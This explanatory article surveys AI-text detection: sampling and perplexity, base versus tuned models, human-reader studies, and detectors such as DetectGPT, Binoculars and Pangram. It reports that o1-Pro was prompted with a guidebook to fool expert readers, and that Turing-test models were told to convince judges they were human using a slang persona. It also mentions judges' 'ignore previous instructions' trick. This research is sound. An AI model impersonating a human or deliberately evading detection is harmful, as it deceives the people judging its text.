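# Can AI-generated text still be detected? People, detectors, and the difference between base and RLHF-tuned models

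## What do "base model", "RLHF" and "detectable" mean?

AI text detection is the attempt to work out whether a person or a language model wrote a text. Teachers check essays, admissions offices check personal statements and journal editors check abstracts, and some of them pay for software such as GPTZero or Pangram. The practice spread quickly after OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT in late 2022. OpenAI released its own detector in early 2023 and withdrew it that July, citing low accuracy.

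Arguments about whether detection works often go unresolved because the two sides mean different things. One side may be thinking of ChatGPT and the other of a quite different kind of model, or one may mean a teacher reading an essay and the other the best software anyone could build.

### Tokens and sampling

A language model works with tokens, each of which can be a word, part of a word, a punctuation mark or a space. Each model has a fixed vocabulary of tokens, typically tens or hundreds of thousands. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) describes writing as a loop. The model gives every token in the vocabulary a score for how well it would follow the text so far, and a formula turns the scores into probabilities. A procedure called the decoder then picks one token and adds it to the end of the text, and the loop starts again.

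In this example, only four words can follow "It rained all", and their scores are 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0. The scores and the first three columns of probabilities come from a toy example by Hydari and Iqbal, but the words are new.

| Next word | Temperature 0.5 | Temperature 1 | Temperature 2 | Temperature 1, top-p 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| day | 0.869 | 0.637 | 0.453 | 0.649 |
| night | 0.087 | 0.202 | 0.255 | 0.206 |
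| summer | 0.043 | 0.142 | 0.214 | 0.145 |
| Tuesday | 0.001 | 0.019 | 0.079 | 0 |

A decoder that always picks the most likely word will write "It rained all day" every time. Most decoders sample instead, drawing a word at random according to the probabilities. At temperature 1, about one draw in five gives "night". The model then scores the whole vocabulary again, and "and" or a full stop, which were very unlikely after "It rained all", become strong candidates after "It rained all night". With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10<sup>94</sup> possible sequences of twenty tokens.

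Temperature controls how random the draw is. The decoder divides each token's score z by the temperature T, so the token's probability is exp(z/T) divided by the sum of exp(z/T) over the whole vocabulary. A low T concentrates probability on the highest-scoring token, and a high T spreads it more evenly.

*The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (2019) introduced top-p sampling, which cuts off the unlikely end of the list. Starting with the most likely token, the decoder adds tokens until their probabilities total at least p, then rescales those probabilities to sum to 1. In the table, with p set to 0.95, "day" and "night" total only 0.839, so the decoder also keeps "summer", which brings the total to 0.981. "Tuesday" is left out and can't be chosen. Both settings matter for detection because many detectors measure how predictable the wording is, and anyone running a model can change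 that without changing the model itself.

### From base model to assistant

The scores come from training. In the first and usually largest stage, pretraining, developers run the model over a huge amount of existing text and adjust it to give a higher probability to the token that actually came next. A model that has had only this training is a base model. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, is the classic example.

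Base models contain a lot of knowledge but are awkward to talk to. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) gives the opening "The president of the united states in 2006 was" to Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large model from Meta. Its continuation names George W. Bush, then moves on to the governor of Florida, executive orders, a treaty on plant varieties and the weekday on which 2009 began. Tülu 3 405B, a model that has had further training, answers the same opening in two tidy sentences with Bush's name and his dates in office.

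All the training that happens between those two kinds of model is called post-training. OpenAI's paper on InstructGPT, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), set out the standard early recipe. The first step is instruction tuning, in which the model trains on example requests paired with good answers, still by predicting the next token, until it reliably answers requests. Next, people compare answers to the same request and mark which they prefer, and a second model, the reward model, learns from those preferences to score answers. Finally, the language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning adjusts the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely. The last two steps together are called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

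Tuning InstructGPT took a modest amount of data, which Lambert puts at around 10,000 examples for instruction tuning, 33,000 prompts for the reward model and 31,000 for the reinforcement learning. The effect was still large enough that human raters preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to those of the original GPT-3, which has 175 billion.

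Instruction tuning trains the model to imitate one specific answer, token by token. RLHF scores whole responses, and the training signal is only that one response is better than another. Lambert describes this preference stage as largely about style, meaning the warmth, tone and formatting that users expect from a chatbot. Because this stage most shapes how a chatbot sounds, it is an obvious place to look for what makes chatbot prose recognisable.

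RLHF may not explain every difference between base models and chatbots, because current training recipes have more stages than InstructGPT's did. Tülu 3 went through instruction tuning on about a million examples, then training on about a million preference pairs, then reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics. Other models, including GPT-4o, generated much of its instruction data, so a chatbot can pick up another chatbot's style before any preference training starts. "Tuned model" is the safer term for a model that has been through any post-training, with or without RLHF.

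The term "base model" is also imprecise. *FineInstructions* (2026) describes pretraining on synthetic instructions and answers at a scale normally reached with ordinary web text. A model trained this way has had no post-training in the usual sense, but it has already seen a lot of assistant-like text. In some papers, "base model" means an ordinary chatbot that was not fine-tuned further for the study, so those results are about tuned models.

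### What it means to prompt a base model

A base model only continues the text it is given. Lambert notes that after the prompt "What is the capital of France?", it might continue with "What is the capital of Germany?", because lists of questions are a common kind of text.

Reynolds and McDonell (2021), in *Prompt Programming for Large Language Models*, describe a similar case with GPT-3. They wrote "Translate French to English:" followed by a French sentence, and the usual failure was that the model added another French sentence. They explain that the model's probabilities cover all the ways any person might continue the text, including many the user never had in mind, so a good prompt has to rule out the unwanted ones. The most reliable fix was to write the label "French:", the sentence, and then the label "English:" with nothing after it, so that only a translation could sensibly come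 next. With no worked examples in the prompt, this raised one GPT-3 version's score from 18.7 to 33.3 on a standard measure of overlap with human translations. Since the model hadn't changed, the prompt was mostly responsible for the low score.

Prose works the same way. When OpenAI's researchers gave GPT-3 the first sentence of a news story, it often treated the sentence as a tweet and continued with made-up replies. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020) describes how they fixed this by putting three real news articles in the prompt, followed by the title and subtitle of the article they wanted. GPT-3 then reliably wrote short news articles. A prompt can also make a base model act as a chatbot, up to a point. In *Writing an LLM from scratch, part 24*, Thomas (2025) describes an old trick of starting the prompt with a paragraph that introduces a transcript of a conversation between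 a very intelligent, helpful bot and a human user. The most likely continuation is then a useful reply.

Prompting a base model properly means giving it the opening of the kind of document one wants. Someone who types "Write an essay on the causes of the First World War" may well get back a list of further exam questions, and a reader who finds that odd learns very little about base-model prose. A fair detection experiment gives the model an opening passage, called the prefix, and tests only the continuation.

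### How to score a detector

Detectors make two kinds of mistake, and it is easy to reduce one by making more of the other. Suppose a detector grades 100 human texts and 100 machine texts on a scale from 1 (looks human) to 4 (looks machine-written).

| Grade | Human texts | Machine texts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 5 |
| 2 | 30 | 15 |
| 3 | 9 | 30 |
| 4 | 1 | 50 |

To turn grades into decisions, someone has to choose a threshold, the lowest grade that gets a text flagged as machine-written. The same detector has different error rates at different thresholds. If only grade 4 is flagged, it wrongly flags 1 human text in 100, a false positive rate of 1%, and misses 50 of the 100 machine texts, a false negative rate of 50%. Lowering the threshold to grade 3 raises the false positive rate to 10% and cuts the false negative rate to 20%. At grade 2, the rates are 40% and 5%.

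AUROC describes the detector without requiring a threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen machine text gets a higher grade than a randomly chosen human one, with ties counting as half. Here the machine text gets the higher grade in the equivalent of 9,085 of the 10,000 possible pairs, so the AUROC is about 0.91. Random guessing would give 0.5, and perfect separation would give 1.

AUROC alone can mislead. Another detector could grade the human texts identically but give grade 4 to only 2 machine texts and grade 3 to 78. Its AUROC would be 0.88, only slightly lower than the first detector's. But a school that accepts wrongly flagging one human text in a hundred has to use grade 4 as its threshold, and at that threshold the second detector catches 2 machine texts while the first catches 50. For this reason, *ARB* (2026), a benchmark for detectors, uses the share of machine texts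 caught at a 1% false positive rate as its main measure and treats AUROC as secondary.

The false positive rates of real detectors can change with the threshold even more than the toy detector's. *Who Writes What* (2025) lists these rates for GLTR, a 2019 tool that checks how predictable each word is to a language model. GLTR flagged every human text in the test collection at a threshold of 0.25, 21% at 0.75, and only 0.05% at 0.95. Another detector, Binoculars, never exceeded 0.07% at these thresholds. An error rate therefore means little without its threshold, and the same threshold can produce very different error rates on different detectors.

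The usual remedy is to fix the false positive rate first. *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing* (2026) sets the threshold at the 99th percentile of human abstracts' scores, so that 1% of them score at or above it, and then counts how many AI rewrites score that high. This requires texts of known origin, which are often hard to find. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) could measure false positives because the researchers had essays submitted before ChatGPT came out. It gives no false negative rate of its own, since nobody knows which later applicants used AI.

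Many commercial detectors can return "mixed" as well as "human" or "AI", which complicates measuring their error rates. For the admissions essays, GPTZero's false positive rate rose about tenfold when the researchers counted "mixed" as AI and also accepted less confident verdicts.

### Detectable by whom?

Whether a text is detectable depends on who or what is checking it, and software is only one possibility. OpenAI tested GPT-3's news articles on about 80 ordinary Americans per model, to see how well an average person on the internet would do. Someone who reads chatbot prose every day may have learned its tells, the features of wording or structure that are much more common in machine text than in human text. Software can also measure things no reader could, such as the probability of every word. The company that runs a model can build a watermark into its word choices, a statistical pattern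 that only someone with the key can check for. A watermarked text might get past ordinary readers, experienced readers and software without the key, and still be obvious to the key holder.

People often confuse three claims. One is that today's chatbots are detectable. This claim concerns particular tuned models writing in their usual manner, and the readers and software that exist now.

Another is that current detectors miss text from base models. Xu, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Base Models Look Human To AI Detectors*, gave two versions of the small model Llama-3-8B the first sentence of human-written passages and ran the continuations through GPTZero and Pangram. On average the detectors assigned the base version's text a 96.7% and a 98.8% probability of being human. For the instruction-tuned version the figures were 30.3% and 17.1%. (These are average scores, so they are not false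 negative rates.)

The last and broadest claim is that machine text in general can, or cannot, be told from human text. It covers any detector anyone might build and models that do not exist yet. A serious argument that it cannot is that pretraining pushes a model to match the way people write, and a perfect match would leave nothing to detect unless there was a watermark. No actual model is known to match perfectly, and Reynolds and McDonell took it as obvious that GPT-3 did not.

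Evidence for one of these claims is weak evidence for the others. If chatbot text is easy to spot, the reason may only be traits introduced in post-training. If GPTZero and Pangram classify base-model text as human, that may be because of the features they learned in training. Xu and colleagues suspect that current detectors track the by-products of instruction tuning more than anything common to all machine text. A detector trained on base-model continuations might do better, and the Llama result can't rule that out.

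## Can people tell machine-written prose from human prose?

Most people are little better than chance at telling chatbot prose from human prose. A few are very good at it, and those researchers have found so far mostly edit or write with chatbots for work. Much of the apparent disagreement between experiments comes from testing different kinds of readers.

### Five good readers and 300 articles

Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, hired freelancers to judge whether 300 English non-fiction articles were written by a human or a chatbot. Half came from American publications such as the New York Times and National Geographic, and a chatbot wrote a counterpart to each from the same title and subtitle. Most articles were several hundred words long. The freelancers saw them in random order and without titles, so they couldn't easily match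 the pairs. For each article they gave a verdict, rated their confidence from 1 to 5, marked the clues they had used, and wrote a paragraph explaining their decision. They got no feedback on whether their answers were right.

The study began with five readers and 60 articles, half of them written by OpenAI's GPT-4o. The four readers who did not use chatbots for writing flagged 57% of the GPT-4o articles and 52% of the human ones as machine-written, about what guessing would produce. The fifth reader, who edited chatbot text every day, classified almost all the articles correctly.

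Russell and colleagues then looked for more people with that background. Ten editors and writers who often used chatbots judged five articles that had fooled most of the original readers. Five of the ten got at least four right, and four of those five then scored at least 90% on the full set of 60. These four and the original daily editor became the study's "experts".

The experts had to score 90% on the first batch to get the job, so selection partly explains their results on that batch. The other four batches, with 240 new articles, are a fairer test.

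| Source of the machine articles | Majority vote caught | Individual experts caught | Human articles individuals wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100% | 87–97% | 0–7% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 100% | 80–100% | 0–30% |
| GPT-4o, paraphrased | 100% | 87–100% | 0–10% |
| o1-Pro | 97% | 17–100% | 0–10% |
| o1-Pro, "humanised" | 100% | 0–100% | 0–23% |

The majority vote of the five never flagged a human-written article and missed only one machine-written article, which came from o1-Pro, a reasoning model OpenAI released during the study. Of the detectors Russell and colleagues ran on the same articles, only Pangram did about as well.

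For the paraphrased batch, GPT-4o rewrote its articles sentence by sentence. It also had to use the names of real people from the human versions, because the experts had learned to spot invented ones. For the humanised batch, Russell and colleagues paid the experts to list the clues they looked for and compiled the answers into a guidebook. They gave o1-Pro the guidebook and sample articles, and told it to write something that would fool a reader using the guidebook. The experts' confidence fell, and they gave 15% of their verdicts the lowest confidence rating, but the vote was still right on all 60 articles.

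Individual experts were much less reliable than the five voting together. Over all five batches, they caught between 59% and 97% of the machine articles and wrongly flagged between 1% and 12% of the human ones. One expert, who had no experience with Claude, flagged 30% of the human articles in the Claude batch. Voting helped because the experts looked for different things and so tended to make different mistakes. For example, one watched for stock names such as Emily and Sarah, while another checked whether the quotations sounded like real speech.

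### What the experts noticed

Word choice came up in 53% of the experts' explanations. They knew words that chatbots overused, such as "testament", "crucial" and "vibrant". Sentence structure came up in 36%, including the "not only ... but also" pattern and lists that always had three items. About a quarter of the explanations mentioned grammar, usually because it was too clean, and nearly as many mentioned a lack of originality. The experts also noticed that every person quoted in a machine-written article sounded like the article itself, and that the endings were neat and vaguely hopeful.

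The guidebook removed only some of these clues. Vocabulary came up in 57% of correct explanations for ordinary o1-Pro articles and 42% for humanised ones. The humanised articles often named real people, but gave them titles like "Dr." and "Prof." far more often than journalists do.

The four non-experts relied on worse clues than the experts did. They treated any fancy word as a sign of AI, while the experts looked for specific ones. They also took a neutral tone as evidence of AI, so they flagged a lot of ordinary journalism. And they expected people to write more grammatically than chatbots, when the reverse is true.

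Even good clues can mislead. When the experts wrongly flagged a human article, 31% of their explanations mentioned vocabulary, typically because a journalist had used a word like "delve". Clues also go out of date. In *Can you teach yourself to detect AI writing?*, the linguist Rodriguez Louro (2026) lists "quietly" and the "not X, but Y" construction among the current clues, but warns that no single clue is proof and that a model update can remove one within months. She thinks the em dash, the most famous clue, never worked very well. In one informal test with the same prompt, ChatGPT used eight em dashes in 573 words, while Gemini and Meta AI used none.

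Experiments with readers also lag behind the models. The newest model in Russell's study dates from December 2024, so it is uncertain how well the same experts would recognise text from the chatbots of late 2026. Chatbots have since become better at detecting machine-written text. GPT-4o with the experts' guidebook did much worse than the experts, but *Frontier models need only one text* (2026) reports that the newest chatbots match specialised detectors with only a simple prompt.

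### Why most readers do badly

The best-known study to find that people can't reliably identify machine-written prose predates today's chatbots. In *Human heuristics for AI-generated language are flawed*, Jakesch, Hancock and Naaman (2022) asked 4,600 people to judge whether a person or an AI had written short personal profiles like those on Airbnb, dating sites and freelance marketplaces. In the three main experiments, people were right 50 to 52% of the time, about as often as if they had guessed.

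The machine profiles came from GPT-2 and GPT-3, which the researchers had trained further on tens of thousands of real profiles. These models had not been through RLHF, so they had no chatbot style for anyone to recognise. The result is therefore weak evidence about whether people can spot ChatGPT, though it is better evidence about the intuitions they bring to the task.

Jakesch and colleagues compared the features that made readers suspicious with the features that were more common in machine-written profiles. Readers were right to suspect nonsense and repetition. But they also suspected grammatical mistakes, long words and unusual word pairs, all of which were more common in human-written profiles. They trusted profiles that mentioned family or used "I", although neither feature helped distinguish human-written profiles from machine-written ones.

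The profiles still contained useful evidence. A separate group of people marked profiles as nonsensical or repetitive without having to guess who wrote them, and a simple rule based on those marks was right 58.8% of the time. People who judged authorship directly were right only 51.7% of the time, because misleading cues cancelled out the useful ones.

The researchers then picked machine-written profiles with the features readers trusted. Readers judged 65.7% of these to be human-written, compared with 51.7% of the profiles people had written.

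People also couldn't reliably tell AI-generated poems from human ones. Porter and Machery (2024), in *AI-generated poetry is indistinguishable from human-written poetry*, had ChatGPT 3.5 write poems in the style of ten poets, from Chaucer to the living poet Dorothea Lasky. They used the first poems it produced, without picking the best. Each of 1,634 people judged ten poems, five by a human poet and five by ChatGPT, and they were right 46.6% of the time.

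With more than 16,000 judgments, that accuracy is too far below 50% to be chance. Readers must have perceived some difference between the two kinds of poem and drawn the wrong conclusion from it, so the poems were not strictly indistinguishable, despite the paper's title.

Porter and Machery think readers liked the simpler machine poems and, because they expected machine poems to be bad, assumed a human had written them. In a second experiment, people did rate the ChatGPT poems higher for overall quality, and they gave poems lower ratings when told a machine had written them. About 90% of the readers in the first experiment read poetry a few times a year at most.

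The computer scientist Ernest Davis discussed the same experiments in his reply, *ChatGPT's Poetry is Incompetent and Banal* (2024). He, Porter and Machery could all be right, since people who rarely read poetry may well prefer banal poems. Preferences in prose also depend on the reader's training. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025), readers with a graduate degree in creative writing strongly preferred human passages to imitations by prompted chatbots, while other college-educated readers thought the imitations were better written.

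More recent studies have mostly found that untrained readers do badly. *Is it Cake or is it AI?* (Ramos, 2026) reviewed 30 studies from 2025 and early 2026, covering text, images and voices. Of 24 accuracy estimates for text, only two were clearly above 50%. In one of those two, 576 Hungarian readers correctly classified 66% of narrative texts.

The "clearly" in that count depends on how Ramos calculated the uncertainty in each estimate, which took into account the number of readers but not how many texts each one judged. By that test, a study with two readers can't pass even if both get everything right. In one such study, two people who assess applicants to a physical therapy course identified machine-written personal statements with 97% and 99% accuracy. Russell's five experts would fail too, although they were right on about 91% of 1,500 individual judgments. The review is good evidence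 about the average reader, but it could hardly have detected a few exceptional ones.

*Can Humans Tell?* (Loth, Kappes and Pahl, 2026) also reports that readers can't identify machine-written news, but the study adds little. About 98% of the items were machine-written, which leaves very little human text for comparison. The reported counts are also inconsistent, because 1,054 people who each judged at least five items would have produced at least 5,270 judgments, but the paper reports 2,318.

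Knowing a subject well does not seem to be enough to recognize machine-written prose. *Do LLMs produce texts with "human-like" lexical diversity?* (2025) cites a study in which applied linguists could not tell which research abstracts were machine-written. In Ramos's review, experienced surgeons correctly judged 54% of full-length manuscripts in their own field. Both groups knew what good work in their field looked like, but they may not have known how chatbots write.

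### What makes readers more accurate

The evidence is mixed on whether practice explains the skill of Russell's experts. *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts* (Milička, Marklová and colleagues, 2025) found that how often people used AI made no difference to their accuracy.

The kind of chatbot use may matter more than the amount. One of Russell's four non-experts used chatbots every day, but worked in finance and did not use them for writing. Someone who edits chatbot drafts sees a lot of prose they know is machine-written, which is a kind of training. But six of the ten people Russell's team recruited for that experience failed the entry tests. Some of the experts' skill may be talent, which the study can't separate from training.

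In an experiment, people can learn from feedback to tell machine-written prose from human prose. Milička and colleagues showed each of 254 Czech speakers 17 pairs of passages about 100 words long. In each pair, GPT-4o had written one passage and a person the other, and both continued the same opening text. Half of the participants saw the right answer after each pair. They were right 65.1% of the time, and the others 55.4%. Only the group with feedback improved during the session.

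Feedback seems to have worked partly by weakening readers' tendency to assume, wrongly, that the passage that was easier to read was the human one. Among readers without feedback, the odds of a correct answer were almost eight times higher when they found the human passage easier. With feedback, the ratio fell to about three and a half, even though nobody had told the participants what to look for.

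Earlier attempts at training had helped readers less. *A Cross-Cultural Assessment of Human Ability to Detect LLM-Generated Fake News* (2025) describes a 2021 experiment in which guidelines and worked examples raised accuracy on GPT-3 text only to about 55%. Jakesch and colleagues gave some readers feedback after every profile, but it made no difference, probably because the profiles had few reliable clues to learn. GPT-4o's text, by contrast, has recurring patterns that readers can learn to recognize.

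| Study | Readers | Machine text | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jakesch and colleagues | General public | Short profiles, GPT-2 and GPT-3 | 50–52% |
| Porter and Machery | General public | Poems, ChatGPT 3.5 | 46.6% |
| Milička and colleagues | Czech speakers, no feedback | Passages in pairs, GPT-4o | 55.4% |
| Milička and colleagues | Czech speakers, with feedback | Passages in pairs, GPT-4o | 65.1% |
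| Russell and colleagues | Four non-experts | Articles, GPT-4o | about 53% |
| Russell and colleagues | Five experts, individually | Articles, three models | about 91% |

Longer texts give readers more evidence of who or what wrote them. *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions* tested this with economic games in which either a person or a model made the decisions. Raters who saw only the decisions could rarely identify the model's. When they could also read the reasons for a decision, they did better than chance in all but one game.

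Time probably also matters. Russell's readers read roughly 8 to 12 articles an hour, while readers in Jakesch's study typically spent 14 seconds on a profile. But the surgeons' manuscripts were about 2,500 words long, so length doesn't help much if readers don't know what to look for.

The clues available to readers depend on the genre. Russell's non-experts did slightly better on stories, identifying 62.5% of the machine-written ones. The human stories came from Reddit and were full of slang and capital letters, a style nobody had asked the chatbot to imitate. Different human stories might have removed the advantage.

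Offering readers a bonus for accuracy did not help in the one experiment described here that tried it, probably because they were looking for the wrong things. Jakesch and colleagues offered half of the readers of dating profiles a $3 bonus, on top of $1.40, for getting at least 9 out of 12 right, and their accuracy stayed at about 52%.

Warning people about AI-generated text may help them spot it, because outside experiments they often aren't looking for it. In a small conversation study in Ramos's review, people who knew that their partner might be a chatbot were right 85% of the time, compared with 52% for those who didn't know. Only 21 people took part, so the size of the effect is very uncertain.

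Milička and colleagues cite an earlier study which found that judging a pair of texts is easier than judging a single text. With a pair, the reader can compare the two and knows that exactly one is machine-written. Their own participants judged pairs, which makes the 55.4% they scored without feedback look even weaker.

At the other extreme, *Ability of AI detection tools and humans* asked readers to sort texts into five categories, from purely human through several mixtures to purely AI. They were right 19% of the time, about the same as the 20% expected from guessing.

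### Conversation and the persona prompt

In a Turing test, a person chats with an unseen partner and tries to tell whether it is human. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, Jones and Bergen (2025) used the harder version, in which a judge chats with a person and a machine at the same time and decides which is the person. The conversations lasted up to five minutes, and the judges were students and paid online participants.

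The researchers told all the language models to convince the judge that they were human. For some games, they also told the model to play an introverted young person who knew internet culture and used slang.

| Model | Chosen as the human, without the persona | With the persona |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | 36% | 73% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 38% | 56% |
| GPT-4o | 21% | not tested |

With the persona, judges chose GPT-4.5 over the real person almost three times out of four. The model was the same in both conditions, so much of what had given it away was a writing style that a prompt could change. GPT-4.5's results therefore depend heavily on its prompt.

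The test is weaker evidence about essays and articles. A typical game had eight short messages, which left little room for the formulaic structure and tidy endings that Russell's experts noticed. Judges could also test how the other side reacted, which a reader can't do. They were most accurate when they said something strange or tried a trick such as telling the other side to ignore its previous instructions. Judges' experience with chatbots made no consistent difference, but Jones and Bergen did not look specifically for people who edit chatbot prose.

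### Do confident readers know what they miss?

Many people say they can always spot AI writing. The standard objection is that they would believe this even if they missed most of it, because nobody corrects them when they mistake machine-written text for a person's. They may also be wrong about some of the texts they do flag.

Everyday accusations can't show whether people can recognise machine-written prose. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) examines Amazon reviews that accuse a book of being machine-written, and leaves open whether the reviewers are recognising AI text or wrongly suspecting human authors. Testing this requires both human and machine texts whose origin the researchers know. The human texts are needed because a reader who flags everything would catch every machine text without being able to tell the two apart.

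For most people, the objection is right. Russell's four non-experts performed at chance but rated their confidence at 4.03 out of 5 on average, only a little below the experts' 4.39 on the same articles. In the Czech experiment, readers who got no feedback did worst when they felt most certain, and more than half of those answers were wrong. Readers who got feedback were about as confident on average, but they were usually right when they felt certain.

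The objection does not account for the results of Russell's experts. The researchers knew where every article came from and counted both misses and false alarms. The experts got no feedback, so they could not have learned the answers as they went along.

One of the five experts still ran into this problem. This expert caught between 87% and 100% of the machine articles in each of the first three batches. Later articles came from o1-Pro, which often used contractions and slang, and the expert took these as signs of a human writer. The expert caught 17% of o1-Pro's ordinary articles and none of its humanised ones, and received no feedback that would have revealed the mistakes.

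## How do automatic detectors work?

Most detectors work in one of two ways. Likelihood methods use a language model to measure how predictable a text is, and flag it if it is too predictable. Trained classifiers learn to distinguish human from machine writing from large collections of both.

### Perplexity

A language model can score an existing text as well as write a new one. At each position it gives a probability to the token that actually comes next, and the "surprise" of that token is minus the natural logarithm of its probability. In the earlier "It rained all" example, "day" had a probability of 0.637 at temperature 1, so its surprise is 0.45. "Tuesday" had a probability of only 0.019, so its surprise is 3.96. The average surprise over a whole text is its log-perplexity. (Perplexity itself is e raised to that power, so both measures rank texts in the same order.)

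The simplest likelihood method flags a text when its log-perplexity falls below a threshold. *DetectGPT* (2023) describes this as then the most common way to detect machine text without training examples.

Machine text tends to have low perplexity partly because language models resemble each other. Pretraining adjusts every model to minimize the average surprise of its training text, so a word that is likely under one model is usually likely under another. Sampling settings also affect perplexity. In the toy example, words drawn at temperature 1 have an average surprise of 0.96. The average falls to 0.62 at temperature 0.5, because the decoder picks "day" more often, and rises to 1.34 at temperature 2. A person writing about real weather has a particular day in mind and may well need an improbable word.

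Post-training tends to concentrate probability on a few favoured phrasings, much as lowering the sampling temperature does. Both effects make text more predictable, so likelihood-based detectors work best on text from a tuned model sampled at a low temperature.

Detectors that rely on perplexity alone still make bad mistakes. *Technical Report on the Pangram AI-Generated Text Classifier* (Emi and Spero, 2024) points out that these detectors mistake the Declaration of Independence for AI-generated text. It appears in models' training data, so the models can predict its wording.

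The opposite mistake happens when someone gives a chatbot an odd request. Hans, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2024) call this the capybara problem in *Spotting LLMs With Binoculars*. They asked GPT-4 for a few sentences about a capybara that is an astrophysicist. The word "astrophysics" is expected given the request, but a detector has only the answer, where "capybara" and "astrophysics" are a very improbable pair. The passage had a log-perplexity of 2.20, well above the average for both human and machine text.

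### DetectGPT's curvature test

DetectGPT compares a text with slightly altered copies of itself. A small model called T5 rewrites a few words at a time to produce many variants. A language model, ideally the one suspected of writing the text, then computes the log-probability of the original and of each variant. The score is the difference:

d = log p(original) − average of log p(variants)

Suppose a machine-written passage has a log-probability of −150 and its variants average −165. The score is the difference, 15, so DetectGPT flags the passage. A human passage might have a log-probability of −190 and variants averaging −193, for a score of only 3.

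The test works because a model picks words to which it gives a high probability, so almost any change makes the passage less likely. People don't choose words that way, so changing one of theirs can raise the probability as easily as lower it. Machine text therefore tends to sit near a local peak of the probability function, where the curve bends downwards on every side, which is the "curvature" in the method's name. On machine-written news articles, DetectGPT's AUROC was more than 0.1 higher than that of the best earlier likelihood method for several source models.

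Scoring all those variants is slow. *Fast-DetectGPT* (2023) instead compares the actual token at each position of the original text with the model's alternatives, which takes only one pass through the model. Both methods still require choosing a scoring model, and the model that wrote a suspicious essay is usually unknown or unavailable. DetectGPT also failed on the capybara passage, which scored 0.14, below the 0.17 threshold for machine-written text.

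### Binoculars

Binoculars asks how surprising a text is compared with how surprising any text would be in the same context. It uses two closely related models, the base model Falcon-7B and its tuned version, Falcon-7B-Instruct. For a text of L tokens, let p be the base model's probabilities and q the tuned model's:

log-perplexity = −(1/L) Σ<sub>i</sub> log q<sub>i</sub>(x<sub>i</sub>)

log-cross-perplexity = −(1/L) Σ<sub>i</sub> Σ<sub>v</sub> p<sub>i</sub>(v) log q<sub>i</sub>(v)

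Binoculars score = log-perplexity ÷ log-cross-perplexity

Here x<sub>i</sub> is the token at position i, and v runs over the vocabulary. The log-perplexity uses the tokens that are in the text. The log-cross-perplexity replaces each of them with every token in the vocabulary, weighted by the probability the base model assigns it at that position. A score below 0.901 counts as machine-written.

The capybara passage scored 0.73. Since its log-perplexity was 2.20, its log-cross-perplexity must have been about 3.0, which means the context made almost any continuation surprising. The passage would have needed a log-perplexity of at least 2.7 to pass as human.

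The "It rained all" example shows what raises or lowers the ratio. Suppose the tuned model has the temperature-1 probabilities from before, and the base model's probabilities are a little more spread out, with 0.50 for "day", 0.25 for "night", 0.20 for "summer" and 0.05 for "Tuesday". The log-cross-perplexity is then 0.50 × 0.45 + 0.25 × 1.60 + 0.20 × 1.95 + 0.05 × 3.96, about 1.21.

| What picks the word | Average surprise | Average score |
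|---|---|---|
| Tuned model, temperature 0.5 | 0.62 | 0.51 |
| Tuned model, temperature 1 | 0.96 | 0.79 |
| Base model, temperature 1 | 1.21 | 1.00 |
| Tuned model, temperature 2 | 1.34 | 1.11 |

Both scores below the threshold come from the tuned model at ordinary or cautious settings. The base model scores 1 by definition, because the log-cross-perplexity averages over its own choices. Binoculars is therefore well suited to detecting chatbot text, and base-model text should be harder for it to detect. Hans and colleagues did detect continuations by the base models LLaMA-2-7B and Falcon-7B, but the toy calculation assumes plain sampling at temperature 1, and more cautious sampling would lower the scores.

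Binoculars caught over 90% of ChatGPT's texts in Hans and colleagues' tests while wrongly flagging only 0.01% of human ones, but it seems to work less well on newer chatbots. In *GPTZero*, the company's paper on its own detector, Adam, Cui and colleagues (2026) tested Binoculars on text from four chatbots of late 2025, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. At a 1% false positive rate, it caught 42% of the generated essays and none of the generated scientific abstracts. Its AUROC on abstracts was 0.40, which is below chance, so it tended to rate human abstracts as more machine-like than generated ones. Adam and colleagues attribute this to the old models Binoculars uses for scoring. They sell a competing product, and they ran Binoculars with a pair of Llama 2 models instead of the Falcon pair, so I would trust the direction of this result more than the exact figures.

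Some newer methods combine the two approaches. *AdaDetectGPT* starts from log-probabilities and learns from training data which function of them best separates human from machine text.

### How Pangram trains its classifier

Pangram's detector is a neural network that takes in text and outputs a verdict without calculating perplexity. Most of the ingenuity is in choosing its training examples.

Emi and Spero, who founded the company, started with about 28 million human documents from 2021 or earlier, before ChatGPT could have contaminated them. They then had language models write a "synthetic mirror" of particular documents, a text on the same topic and of about the same length. *DAMAGE* (2025) gives examples of the prompts. For a business review, the prompt asks for a review of the same business with the same star rating and length. For a student essay, the model first suggests a title for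 the real essay and then writes a new essay under that title.

If the human half of the collection were mostly restaurant reviews and the machine half mostly history essays, a classifier could score perfectly by recognizing the topic. Mirrors match the human texts in topic and length, so the main difference left is the writing itself.

Most of the pairs were too easy. After a few examples, the network could separate nearly all the others, so it had hardly any errors left to learn from and stopped improving before it had gone through the data once. Adding more randomly chosen examples didn't help, and writing mirrors for all 28 million documents would have cost far too much.

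To solve this, Emi and Spero ran the partly trained network over the pool of human documents and collected the ones it wrongly flagged. They added these to the training set, each with a new mirror, and trained the network again, a method called hard negative mining. Pairing a human review that reads like a chatbot's with a chatbot's review of the same restaurant teaches the network a much finer distinction than a random pair would. The method also targets false positives, which do the most harm.

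The same method also works on machine texts that a detector misses. For a detection competition, Emi, Spero and Masrour (2025, *Pangram at GenAI Detection Task 3*) found the machine texts on which their detector made the largest errors and put them back into the training set with their human-written counterparts.

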